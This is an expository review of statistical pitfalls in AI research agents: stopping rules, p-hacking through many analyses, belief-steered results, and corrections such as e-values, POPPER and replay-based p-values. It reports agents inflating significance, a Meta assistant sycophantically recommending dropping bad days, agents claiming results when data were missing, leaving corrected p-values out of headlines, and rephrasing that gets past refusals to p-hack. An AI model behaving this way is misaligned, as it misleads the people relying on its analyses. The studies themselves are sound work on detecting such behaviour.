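The simplest stopping rule is a fixed budget. SearchOS, for example, ran with limits of 20 searches per agent and 30 minutes in total. A fixed budget limits resource use, but it stops the agent regardless of what it has found.

SearchOS also checks for stalls. It counts the table cells that have a sourced entry and the pieces of evidence the agent has collected. If neither count grows over a set number of steps, the system can change the agent's strategy or stop that line of search. In three runs that the developers show, changing the strategy restarted progress, so a stall may mean only that the current queries no longer work. The counts also can't include missing rows that nobody has identified.

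Sampling the unread results gives a more direct estimate. For example, an agent might read a random 300 of 2,000 unopened search results and find none relevant. If 1% of the 2,000 were relevant, the chance of finding none would be about 5%, so the 2,000 probably include fewer than 20 relevant papers. The sample has to be random because the search engine may have ranked relevant papers with unusual wording near the bottom. Sampling also can't reveal papers that the search never returned.

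The acceptable number of missing papers depends on the question. If 70 trials agree closely on a drug's average effect, 5 more of similar size will hardly change the estimate. But if the question is whether anyone has ever reported a particular side effect, a single missing paper could reverse the answer.

Sun, Wu and Mao (2026), in *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable*, train a model to decide at each step whether to search again. They first measured how often a model's intermediate conclusions were right at different levels of confidence, where confidence depends on the probabilities the model gives to its own words. This lets them estimate the reliability R of a conclusion during training. A step without a search earns

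R − b,

where b is a fixed reference level. A step with a search earns

R(with the retrieved passages) − R(without them).

With b at 0.5, for instance, proceeding at a reliability of 0.8 scores 0.3. A search that raises reliability from 0.4 to 0.7 also scores 0.3, but one that raises it from 0.85 to 0.87 scores only 0.02. Training adds the average of these scores to the usual rewards for a correct answer and a valid format.

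They tested the method on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with at most four Wikipedia searches per question. Compared with HiPRAG, the strongest earlier method in their tests, the model made 20.9% fewer searches on questions that needed one fact and 6.6% more on questions that combined several. Its average accuracy was 69.3%, compared with 67.2% for HiPRAG.

The method rewards confidence even when the model is wrong. A model that firmly believes something false is rewarded for not searching, and a search that finds a page repeating the false claim can also be rewarded. The test questions also had short, known answers. In a literature review, the agent could be right to trust every conclusion it has reached and still have missed a third of the papers.

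## How a search through analyses produces false findings

When published sources don't answer a question, an agent can look for the answer in data. Suppose it has a health survey and wants to know whether a vegetarian diet affects sleep. It must decide how to measure sleep, whom to include and what to adjust for. Three measures of sleep, four age groups, and the choices of whether to adjust for income and whether to exclude shift workers already give 48 analyses. Most of them are defensible, and an agent with a large budget can run them all.

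### P-values and forking paths

Researchers usually judge such an analysis by its p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if there is no real effect. By convention, a result is statistically significant if its p-value is 0.05 or less, so one test of an effect that doesn't exist gives a false positive 5% of the time. With k independent tests of such effects, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 64% for 20 tests and over 99% for 100. P-hacking means trying several analyses and reporting one that came out significant as if it were the only one tried.

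Analyses of the same data usually overlap, which lowers these figures. The table shows the chance of at least one false positive when the test results follow a bell curve and every pair has the same correlation.

| Analyses | Independent | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 42% | 16% |
| 100 | over 99% | 78% | 22% |

When the results of different analyses are correlated, a search through them is less likely to produce a false positive than if they were independent, but any false positive is harder to recognise. At a correlation of 0.9, if one analysis is significant by chance, each of the others has about a 60% chance of being significant too. An agent that reruns its analysis with slightly different settings may therefore report a chance finding as robust.

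Overlap between analyses may not reduce the risk by much in practice. In *editorial screening when science is cheap*, a blog summary of a paper on how journals select articles, dyb gives an estimate that the analyses behind a paper are equivalent to about 85% as many independent tests. Twenty analyses would then count as 17 independent tests, and the chance of at least one false positive would be 58% instead of 64%.

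In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski asked Claude Code whether a dataset on the behaviour of 100 people contained any interesting patterns. The agent tested all pairwise correlations and group comparisons, then reported the strongest result, that more educated people had fewer leisure activities per month (p = 0.019). Ten variables have 45 pairs, and 45 independent tests on noise would give at least one p-value that low 58% of the time. The agent mentioned its search, so a careful reader could discount the result.

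An analyst can have the same problem after running only one analysis, if the data influenced which one. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken named this the garden of forking paths. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) gives an example. Suppose an agent inspects the data and chooses analysis A with probability 1 − p, where p is the p-value that A would give. Otherwise it runs a different analysis. If there is no real effect, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the agent chooses A half the time. In 4.875% of all cases, it chooses A and gets a p-value of 0.05 or less. So when it reports A, the result is a false positive 9.75% of the time, almost twice the nominal 5%, even though the agent reports a single analysis and calculates it correctly.

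### When another analysis costs two cents

Human analysts p-hack too, but their time has limited how many analyses they can try. If each analysis takes an hour, 100 of them take two and a half working weeks. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had agents fit 100 statistical models per run. A run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, or less than two cents per model, and each model is another chance of a false positive.

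Gunsilius and colleagues measured what agents do with this freedom by giving four frontier agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero. When asked for "one compelling, defensible finding", Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88% of the time. The highest rate among the four was 98%. An analyst who ran independent tests and stopped at the first significant result would need about 15 tests for a 54% chance of one, 41 for 88% and 76 for 98%. Asking for a compelling finding encourages selection, so these rates don't apply to an agent given a fixed hypothesis and method.

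They also reran agents on random subsets of real data to test whether an agent chose the same analysis more often when its result was favourable. Asked for the most statistically compelling result on data from a well-known minimum-wage study, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its analysis when the p-value was favourable. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used the same analysis throughout, so this selection isn't inevitable. On immigration data, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search, yet it chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. An agent's statement that it didn't search for significance is therefore poor evidence that the results didn't influence its choice. Some agents also corrected their p-values for the number of analyses, but this didn't fix the problem because they had chosen which analyses to count after seeing the data.

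### Many agents, one dataset

Analysts disagree even without pressure to find anything. In a study by Silberzahn and colleagues (2018), 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine didn't. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, ran a similar study with 150 Claude Code agents, which tested six hypotheses on ten years of trading data for a US stock-market fund. The agents' results differed substantially, largely because they measured the same concept differently. For example, some measured trading volume in dollars and others in shares.

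*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) tested whether the prompt could steer such differences, using the red-card data, a trial of AI assistance for programmers, and US election surveys. In 4,946 runs, agents based on four 2025 models estimated a quantity that the researchers had chosen in advance. Some prompts were neutral, and others described the hypothesis as plausible or implausible. Two more told the agent to look for support for the hypothesis, and the stronger of these encouraged exploration in the style of p-hacking. Depending on the dataset, the share of runs in which the agent declared the hypothesis supported was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with this stronger prompt than with the one describing the hypothesis as implausible. Describing the hypothesis as plausible instead of implausible made only a modest difference.

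Miao and colleagues found a larger effect of belief. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a short paragraph stating a belief and told it to analyse the data rigorously, without asking for a particular result. They ran 20 agents for each of two opposing beliefs on four questions, such as whether coffee affects health and whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. On the immigration question, they compared the agents with 42 human teams, using estimates of how much support changes for the same rise in immigration. The estimates of human researchers for and against immigration differed by 2.8 percentage points, and those of agents with opposing beliefs differed by 2.0 points. The agents' estimates still differed by 0.8 points when Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures so that any link was accidental. The gap in statistical significance between the two groups of agents was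 about nine times the gap between the two groups of human researchers.

Miao and colleagues' agents each fitted ten models per round for ten rounds, with all earlier results in view, and then chose one of the hundred to report. In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results. The gap between them widened over the following rounds, and again when they chose what to report. This search may explain why belief mattered more than in Bertran and colleagues' study, where agents didn't have to work through a hundred models, but neither team tested that explanation directly. Fixing the quantity to estimate doesn't explain the difference, since Miao and colleagues also tried this and still found a similar gap.

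The agents' notes show how the gap grew. Two agents with opposing beliefs saw almost the same small negative estimates from simple models. The anti-immigration agent treated them as a consistent pattern. The pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries had distorted them, and then adjusted for those differences. Either reaction is reasonable on its own, but each agent was stricter with results that contradicted its belief. The pro-immigration agents also used figures on new arrivals more, and these tended to give positive estimates, while figures on the total number of immigrants tended to give negative ones.

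Across 4,392 analyses that passed a check for major errors, the range containing the middle 95% of estimates was 2.8 times as wide as the average analysis's 95% confidence interval. The choice of analysis therefore added more uncertainty than the limited sample did. The ratio depends on which agents do the analyses, and two thirds of these agents had opposing beliefs.

Reading the final reports wouldn't have revealed much of this. An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 reported analyses, and in a sample of 40, a majority of three human experts passed 31. The reviewers often disagreed, so a pass is weak evidence of quality. But the AI reviewer's pass rates didn't differ significantly between opposing beliefs, so its judgments of quality couldn't have separated the two sides. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes an analyst's ability to find the truth from whether something other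 than the evidence shapes the conclusion. A review of the finished analysis mostly tests the analyst's ability.

A reviewer who can read the whole session has more evidence to work with. Bertran and colleagues' AI auditor read complete transcripts and rejected 53% and 57% of the runs in the two groups told to look for support, compared with 21% to 23% in the other groups. Those agents had received much more blatant instructions, so there was also more for the auditor to catch. Prompts still shifted the results among the runs that passed.

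### When the user wants a particular answer

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, gave two agents opposite goals and the same data from the 2017–2018 round of NHANES, a large US health survey. One had to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other had to find no relation. Both had to use defensible methods. The first reported a significant association (p = 0.0006), and the second reported none (p = 0.855).

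The two results contradict each other less than the p-values suggest. The first agent estimated a change of −0.0045 points on a depression questionnaire for each additional nanomole of vitamin D per litre of blood. The second estimated +0.0005, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0050 to +0.0060, which includes the first agent's estimate. This interval is more than twice as wide as the first agent's, so the second analysis had less power to detect the effect the first one reported. An agent aiming for a null result can get one by choosing an imprecise method. This toy demonstration had one run on each side and openly biased instructions, so it shows that such a pair of results is possible but not how often it would arise in normal use.

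Steering can also change an agent's verdict while barely changing its estimates. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) reports this effect in Claude Code when it was instructed to choose the defensible result closest to the hypothesis. Twelve of the 20 plans written under this instruction gave no rule for deciding whether the data supported the hypothesis, and at least 10 of those 12 runs concluded that the data did. With the ordinary instruction, 9 of 20 plans had no rule, and only 2 of those 9 runs found support. The verdict is another choice in the analysis, and an agent can make it after all the calculations are finished.

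Pressure for a result can also lead an agent to report one when none is possible. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) includes tasks whose data or code is missing, where the right answer is to say so. When the prompt pushed for confirmation, Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks fell from 100% to 70% and Codex's from 90% to 60%. Their accuracy over all tasks didn't fall, so an average would have hidden these drops.

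### A/B tests at Meta

Agents have also suggested p-hacking to people in the workplace. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps Meta's staff interpret A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a product to randomly chosen users. In a number of sessions, the agent recommended techniques such as removing readings from unfavourable days. The paper attributes this to sycophancy: people who run experiments want positive results, and language models tend to tell users what they want to hear. It doesn't report how often the agent made such recommendations.

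Suppose a change has no effect and an agent tests it for 14 days, with equal, independent daily noise. The chance of a falsely significant improvement is 2.5%, but it rises to about 6% if the agent removes just the worst day and analyses the other 13 as usual. The agent may calculate everything correctly and give a sensible reason for removing the day, such as a public holiday. The reason is still suspect, because the agent looked for it only after seeing that the day was bad.

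The agent could choose which procedures to run, but fixed code already computed every number in its structured reports. This prevents invented numbers, but the agent can still choose a misleading set of correct ones. Meta now audits completed sessions for searches across metrics or time windows, data removed afterwards, and tests extended after someone saw the results. The audit allows free exploration when staff are looking for a fault, but launch decisions are meant to rest on the metrics, success criteria and duration chosen before the test began.

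Coding agents sometimes refuse to p-hack, but Daley and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Asher, Malzahn and colleagues, *Do Claude Code and Codex P-hack?*, as evidence that rephrasing the request can get past the refusal. Miao and colleagues summarise that study and the one by Bertran and colleagues as showing that explicit prompting can lead agents to inflate estimates, while ordinary or merely directional framing shifts results only modestly. Refusals are therefore an unreliable safeguard, and they do little in cases like Meta's, where the agent itself made the suggestion.

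### Can more analysis rule anything out?

Coding agents also make many attempts, yet they often end up with working programs. Fa and Culjak argue that this is because a software agent runs each program against tests, and every failure rules something out. An agent with only an existing dataset can't run an experiment to distinguish between two explanations, so further analysis adds plausible explanations without eliminating any. They conclude that such an agent's results should count as hypotheses until an experiment confirms them.

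Software tests also pass some wrong programs, as HumanEval's did, so the contrast with software is overstated. *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* (Galiani, López and Sosa, 2026) compared agents with chatbots on writing code for economic statistics. The agents removed almost all loud failures, where a script doesn't run or doesn't return every result, but only about half of the silent ones, where the script runs but returns a wrong value. Running the code repeatedly corrects the errors that running it can reveal, and most of the remaining failures were silent.

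If someone sets the software tests in advance, an agent can't improve its score by choosing which ones to take. A p-value from an open-ended analysis lacks this protection, because the agent chooses the test along with the claim.

Existing data can also rule explanations out. At Meta, the agent investigated a metric that looked wrong. By querying the source tables, it found within ten minutes that the system was counting some data twice on days when versions of the experiment rotated. If this explanation was right, the errors would appear on those particular days, so the records could have contradicted it. Predictions from most claims in social science and medicine are less exact, but an agent can still look for one that would fail if its favoured explanation were wrong.

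Running new experiments doesn't prevent selective reporting either. *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) tested Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that run their own machine-learning experiments. The systems used test data during training, favoured easier benchmarks and selected results after seeing them. An agent that reports only the best of twenty new experiments has the same problem as one that reports only the best of twenty analyses of an old dataset.

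Fa and Culjak's argument is strongest for claims about cause. If vegetarians in a survey sleep better because they are younger, the same pattern may appear in next year's survey, and repeating the survey without recording age will never reveal the reason. A trial that assigns diets at random would show that diet was not the cause. Findings due to chance are easier to remove, because the agent can write down one analysis and run it once on data that played no part in the search. A finding that was pure chance has a 2.5% probability of being significant again in the same direction. This protection also weakens as the search grows, since an agent that tests a hundred false findings on the new data can expect two or three of them to pass.

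## Statistical guarantees for agents that test many hypotheses

Statisticians have several methods for limiting false findings when testing many hypotheses. Each method's guarantee holds only under certain conditions, which an agent that can run thousands of analyses may break without anyone noticing.

### Raising the threshold

The simplest remedy is to require stronger evidence when there are more tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate α by the number of tests m. With α at 5% and 100 tests, a result counts as significant only if its p-value is 0.0005 or less. The chance of any false positive is then at most 100 × 0.0005, or 5%. This bound holds even if the tests are correlated, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances.

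The threshold rises slowly as the number of tests, m, grows. Many tests reduce to a z-score, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. If there is no effect, the chance of a z-score beyond ±z falls roughly in proportion to e^(−z²/2), so lowering that chance to α/m takes a threshold of roughly √(2 ln m) when m is large. The last column of the table shows how much data the agent needs, relative to a single test, to keep an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

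| Tests | p-value required | z-score required | √(2 ln m) | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.96 | – | 1× |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 3.48 | 3.03 | 2.4× |
| 10,000 | 0.000005 | 4.56 | 4.29 | 3.7× |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00000005 | 5.45 | 5.26 | 5.0× |

Running a million tests requires only about five times as much data as running one, but an agent that works with an existing dataset can't collect more. If a single test on that dataset has an 80% chance of detecting an effect, the chance falls to 25% when the agent runs 100 tests and to 4% when it runs 10,000.

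An agent that screens 1,000 genes for links to a disease may accept a few false leads in return for more real ones. False-discovery-rate control limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. In the standard procedure, which Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995, the agent sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/m, and reports the first k results. Suppose 100 of the genes have a real link, and an ordinary test at 0.05 would detect each of these with a probability of 80%. On average, the rules then give:

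| Rule | Real links found | False links reported |
|---|---|---|
| p-value of 0.05 or less | 80 | 45 |
| False-discovery-rate control at 5% | 39 | 2 |
| Bonferroni at 5% | 10 | 0.05 |

This guarantee requires independent tests or certain kinds of positive correlation, and it covers the reported list as a whole. If the agent picks the most surprising item for its headline, more than 5% of such headlines may be false. Testing obvious truths can also let more false findings onto the list. If an agent tests only 100 effects that don't exist, there is a 5% chance that the procedure reports any of them. If the agent adds 100 obvious truths, such as that taller people weigh more, the procedure accepts p-values up to about 0.026, and two or three of the non-existent effects join the list.

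Both corrections depend on the right value of m. Agents choose what to count after seeing the data, and they count only the tests they ran. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that the count must include every analysis the agent would have reported if the data had come out differently. On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 specifications and applied Holm's method, a slightly more powerful version of Bonferroni's. This raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, so the result was no longer significant. When the researchers reran the agent on random subsets of the data, its count ranged from 6 to 194, and the runs together settled on 129 distinct analyses. The count of 26 was therefore too low for a valid correction, and correcting for just 38 analyses would have raised the p-value to 1.

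Agents also tend to leave corrected p-values out of their headline results. On simulated data with no real effects, GPT-6.1-Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 corrected the p-values for nearly all of their significant findings, typically to account for more than 300 tests. However, none of the three returned the corrected p-value as its result. Across these agents and a fourth, the opening of the written report gave the corrected p-value for only 7% to 25% of significant findings.

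### Held-out data and how it wears out

An agent can search through any number of analyses without counting its tests if it then runs one chosen analysis on held-out data that played no part in the search. The p-value from that run is valid regardless of how long the search was. However, holding out data reduces the sample available for the final test. If a test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect with the full dataset, it has about a 51% chance with half of it.

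Held-out data gives this protection for only one use. Suppose 1,000 held-out records have yes-or-no labels that nothing can predict, so any method's true accuracy is 50%. An agent submits sets of random guesses and sees only each set's score. It flips the guesses in every set that scored below 50%, then takes a majority vote across all the sets for each record. The vote is right on about 60% of the held-out records after 100 scores and about 79% after 1,000, because each score gives a little information about the labels and the vote combines it. On new records, the vote is still right half the time.

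In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout to slow this wear. A program sits between the agent and the held-out data and answers questions about averages, such as a model's accuracy. It has a tolerance T and a budget B, and it works as follows:

1. The agent submits a question.
2. The program computes the answer on the training data, which the agent can see, and on the held-out data.
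3. If the two answers differ by less than T, give or take some random noise, the program returns the training answer.
4. If they differ by more, the program returns the held-out answer with noise added and reduces B by one.
5. When B reaches zero, the program stops answering.

Suppose T is 4 percentage points and a model gets 60% on the training data. If it gets 59% on the held-out data, the program returns 60%, which the agent already knew. If it gets 51%, the agent learns that its model has overfitted, and the budget falls by one. The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any single record can influence an answer, and so limits how closely the agent can tailor its model to individual records.

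The number of questions the program can answer accurately grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided that few of them reveal overfitting. The held-out set has to grow roughly with the square root of B, the number of such overfitting questions allowed. An agent that tries thousands of variations that look good by chance could therefore exhaust this budget quickly. The noise also makes the method poorly suited to small datasets, and an agent that can open the held-out file can bypass the program. Held-out data of any kind shares the flaws of the original sample, so a confounded result will usually hold up on it too.

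### Writing the plan down first

Researchers can prevent a search through many hypotheses, rather than correct for it afterwards, by preregistering: publicly committing to their hypotheses, methods and analysis plan before they collect data. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, offers a template for experiments in which AI agents are the subjects, such as tests of anchoring, a bias in which a model's estimates drift towards a number it has just seen. Vaccaro ran an anchoring experiment in 2,430 versions, varying the model family, the system prompt, the treatment of outliers and other choices, and the effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Without preregistration, a researcher could pick three models that agree and present them as a robustness check.

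In the template, researchers state the exact model version, the settings, the full text of every prompt, and the limits on tokens, time and retries. The template includes the inference budget because a larger one can change an agent's strategy as well as its performance. Researchers also state the main outcome, the statistical test, the rule for deciding whether the hypothesis holds, and how they will handle refusals and malformed responses. If a language model scores the answers, they register its version and prompt too.

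Most of these fields also apply to an agent that analyses data. The registration for such an agent should also state how many times it will run and how the researcher will combine the results, because running a registered prompt twenty times still produces twenty results to choose from.

Pilot runs are harder to deal with because a researcher can easily try fifteen prompts and register the one that gave the expected pattern. Vaccaro accepts that this can be legitimate development and requires researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried. Disclosure warns the reader but doesn't correct the p-value. Using new data for the confirmatory run reduces the harm, but the result still applies only to a prompt that the researcher picked for its effect.

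When the data already exist, a researcher can't easily prove that nobody looked at them before registering the plan. The model's training data may also have included the results. In the minimum-wage example, Claude Sonnet 5.5 named the original study in 18.7% of its logs. A plan can also leave choices open, as did the agent-written plans described earlier that gave no rule for reaching a verdict. A complete plan makes an agent much less useful, because the agent can no longer respond to unexpected patterns in the data. It can still explore outside the plan and label those results as exploratory, but they need another kind of protection.

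### Evidence that an agent can add up as it goes

An agent often decides whether to run another test after seeing the result of the last one, and ordinary p-values don't account for this. If it adds data in equal batches and retests all the data so far at the 0.05 level after each batch, the chance of at least one false positive is 19% within ten batches and 37% within 100.

With e-values, an agent can test a null hypothesis (that there is no effect) for as long as it likes and stop whenever it wants. An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null is true. It can be read as the payout on a one-dollar bet against the null, which makes no profit on average if the null is true. If the agent starts with one dollar and bets everything it has on each test, its wealth is the product of the e-values so far. Under the null, the probability that this product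 ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α at 5%, the agent can therefore reject the null if the product reaches 20 at any point.

A simple formula converts a p-value into an e-value:

e = 0.5/√p.

If the null is true and p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average of e is exactly 1. Suppose an agent gets p-values of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.2. The e-values are about 2.24, 5 and 1.12, and their product is 12.5, which is below the threshold of 20. A fourth test gives a p-value of 0.04 and so an e-value of 2.5. This raises the product to about 31, and the agent can reject the null. A fourth p-value above 0.25 would have lowered the product.

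This flexibility reduces statistical power. With this formula, a single test needs a p-value of 0.000625 or less to reach 20. The e-value of 31 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.032, whereas Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, would have given 0.0016 for the same results if the agent had planned exactly four independent tests in advance.

Each p-value must also be valid given everything that came before. If the null is true, then whatever the earlier tests showed, the next p-value must have at most a 5% chance of being 0.05 or less, and likewise for every other level. Reusing data can break this condition. An agent that runs the same test ten times on the same data and multiplies the e-values will get a product above 20 whenever the p-value is below about 0.137, so its false-positive rate is almost 14%. Choosing the next test after looking at the data it will use also breaks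 the condition, as does leaving tests with disappointing results out of the product.

### POPPER

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system of agents that uses e-values to test hypotheses such as "gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2" (an immune signalling protein). One agent designs a test of a measurable consequence of the hypothesis, and a second writes and runs the code. POPPER multiplies the e-values from successive tests and accepts the hypothesis once the product reaches 10, which corresponds to an error rate of 10%. Otherwise it continues up to a fixed number of tests.

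In the ZAP70 example, the first test had a p-value of 1, which cut the product to 0.5. The second asked whether the gene's activity correlates with that of related genes across tissues, and its p-value of 0.0088 raised the product to 2.67. The third test returned no p-value. The fourth, on rare variants of the gene, had a p-value of 0.00047 and brought the product to 30.78. (That total comes out right only if the failed test also halved the product, which is the cautious way to count it.)

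To keep each p-value valid, the design agent sees the names of the tables and columns but none of the data. Each test's null hypothesis must also be true whenever the main null hypothesis is true. Otherwise POPPER could find a real effect unrelated to the question and count it as support. A language model therefore rates each proposed test for relevance and discards those that are not relevant enough.

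Huang and colleagues created false hypotheses by shuffling columns of the data, which destroys any real relationship. The table shows how often three versions, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrongly accepted a false hypothesis. DiscoveryBench contains hypotheses from published research in six fields, and the other two sets concern genes that regulate immune signals.

| Version | DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
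|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| Without the relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| Fisher's method instead of e-values | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |

POPPER kept its false positive rate close to the 10% target and accepted 58% to 64% of the true hypotheses. On the two biological sets, the relevance check mattered as much as the statistics. The results also depended on using a capable model. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, POPPER accepted 78% of the false interleukin-2 hypotheses. The statistical guarantee holds only if the model supplies valid p-values and relevant tests.

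POPPER's guarantee assumes that the agents' training was independent of the data, but POPPER analyses public databases that many papers discuss. A model may propose a test because its training data included a report that the result was significant. The error rates measured on shuffled data give little indication of how often this would mislead POPPER on real data, because shuffling removes the reported result.

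Nine computational biologists who had or were pursuing doctorates also tried the interleukin-2 task. Their error rate and power didn't differ significantly from POPPER's, though a sample of nine could easily miss a moderate difference. POPPER was 9.7 times faster and ran 2.5 times as many tests.

Fa and Culjak point to a false positive reported in POPPER's own error analysis. The agent found a significant association between genetic variants and a gene's activity in neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, and took it as evidence of regulation where none existed. Such an association can be real without showing that the gene controls the immune signal in question. Three of the POPPER researchers judged 77% of a sample of 90 proposed tests relevant, while the automatic checker rated 85% as strongly implied by the hypothesis. The checker was therefore somewhat more lenient than the researchers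 about relevance, the condition this case appears to violate.

POPPER also limits errors for only one hypothesis at a time. An agent that runs it on 100 false hypotheses with an error rate (α) of 10% could accept about ten of them. To correct for testing m hypotheses, the agent could require the product of e-values to reach m/α instead of 1/α, which here means 1,000 instead of 10, but few true hypotheses would reach that. Huang and colleagues leave control of the false-discovery rate to future work.

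### Replaying the agent

All these methods require precautions before or during the search. Gunsilius and colleagues offer a correction that applies after an agent has looked at all the data and chosen what to report. It works because a researcher can reset the agent and run it again with no memory of its first attempt.

1. The agent finishes its work and reports an analysis, the code for it and a p-value p.
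2. The researcher draws random subsets of the data and runs the code on each. A subset is favourable if the code gives a p-value of p or less, and unfavourable otherwise.
3. The researcher resets the agent and runs it, with the original prompt, on some subsets from each group.
4. Each new run states its statistical model and null hypothesis, then judges whether they match the original ones.

Let a₁ be the share of runs on favourable subsets that choose the original analysis, and a₀ the share on unfavourable ones. The corrected p-value is

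p·a₁ / (p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₀).

The formula estimates how often a p-value at least as small as the one observed would occur among datasets that contain no real effect and lead the agent to report this analysis. If the results don't influence the agent's choice of analysis, a₁ equals a₀ and the p-value stays the same. In the earlier example, where an agent chose analysis A with probability 1 − p, the corrected p-value is 2p − p². A p-value of 0.05 becomes 0.0975, which matches the false-positive rate in that example.

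On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6-Luna reported that the increase had raised employment, with a p-value of 0.025. In about 3,000 replays, it chose the same analysis on 12.6% of favourable subsets and 7.2% of unfavourable ones. The corrected p-value is 0.043, but its upper confidence bound is 0.052, so the researchers' test no longer rejects the null hypothesis. On data about immigration and support for the welfare state, the correction raised the same model's p-value from 0.012 to 0.030, but the result remained significant.

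The researchers then tested the method on data for which they knew the truth. They asked GPT-6-Luna for a compelling finding from simulated trials of an employment programme and from the data of three published studies, with a fake or shuffled treatment substituted for the real one.

| Setting | Datasets | Significant as reported | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated trial, no effect | 99 | 98.0% | 5.1% |
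| Real studies, no effect | 102 | 97.1% | 5.9% |
| Simulated trial, employment raised by 6.2 points | 99 | 100% | 49.5% |
| Simulated trial, employment raised by 9.6 points | 99 | 100% | 87.9% |

The correction brought the false-positive rate down to about 5%, but it missed half of the smaller effects. A test of employment chosen in advance would have detected 78.8% of them. The correction missed effects partly because the agent rarely repeated its original analysis. In the first setting, it did so on 10.1% of favourable subsets and 0.31% of unfavourable ones. For 19 of the 99 datasets, no replay matched the original analysis, and the method counts such results as not significant.

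How strongly an agent selects among its results depends on the model and the setting. Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no such selection on the minimum-wage data. It declined to lead with its most striking result, writing that this would mean picking the smallest p-value "from about 30 looks". Disguising the dataset barely changed how it selected. But the same model reported a significant effect on 74% of the simulated trials with no effect. GPT-6-Luna did so on all 34 datasets from one of the three published studies. The absence of selection in one setting therefore doesn't justify skipping the correction in another.

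The cost comes almost entirely from rerunning the agent. In some experiments, the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as the code took to run it. The first setting in the table used 640 replays per dataset. At $1.68 per run, the price Miao and colleagues paid on a different task, correcting one p-value would cost about $1,075.

The method doesn't cover a person who revises the prompt after seeing results, because nobody can replay that person's decisions. It assumes that the agent describes its analysis truthfully, that its code is correct, and that the data consist of independent units, which rules out most time series. An open-ended request such as "find me something interesting" may lead to so many different analyses across replays that the original almost never recurs.

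The mathematical guarantee also holds only as the dataset grows and the subsets become a vanishing fraction of it. The simulations with agents used subsets of 10%, but the minimum-wage and immigration examples used more than a third of the restaurants or countries, so their corrected p-values are less certain than the simulations suggest. With smaller subsets, an agent may choose differently because it has less data, and more replays won't fix that.

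If new data are available, running the agent's chosen code on them once is simpler than the replay correction and detects real effects more often. In the simulated trials with the smaller effect, this gave a significant result 67.9% of the time on new datasets of the original size, compared with 49.5% for the replay correction.

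## What complete research runs show: use of evidence, fabrication and the value of more time

Several recent studies let agents carry a project from a question to a finished paper, then examine both the paper and the work behind it.

### How agents treat the evidence they collect

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific domains. In some tasks, the agent must carry out a known procedure, such as a molecular simulation. In others, it must choose tests and interpret the results to work out something hidden, such as which metal ions a solution contains. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B inside one of two scaffolds, the software that passes a model's requests to tools and returns the results.

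To study the reasoning, the researchers turned a sample of transcripts into graphs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each relevant step as a hypothesis, a test, evidence, a judgement, an update or a commitment to a hypothesis. It also linked related steps and backed every label and link with a quotation from the transcript. Suppose an agent proposes that a solution contains silver, adds chloride, sees no precipitate and drops the idea. The graph shows a hypothesis, a test, contradicting evidence and an update, which together count as a refutation-driven revision. If the agent sees no precipitate and carries on without using that result, the transcript counts as a case of ignored evidence.

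| Pattern | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|
| The agent never updates a belief | 71% |
| The agent ignores a result it gathered | 68% |
| The agent states a hypothesis and never tests it | 53% |
| The agent revises a belief after a refutation | 26% |
| The agent tests one hypothesis with several independent lines of evidence | 7% |

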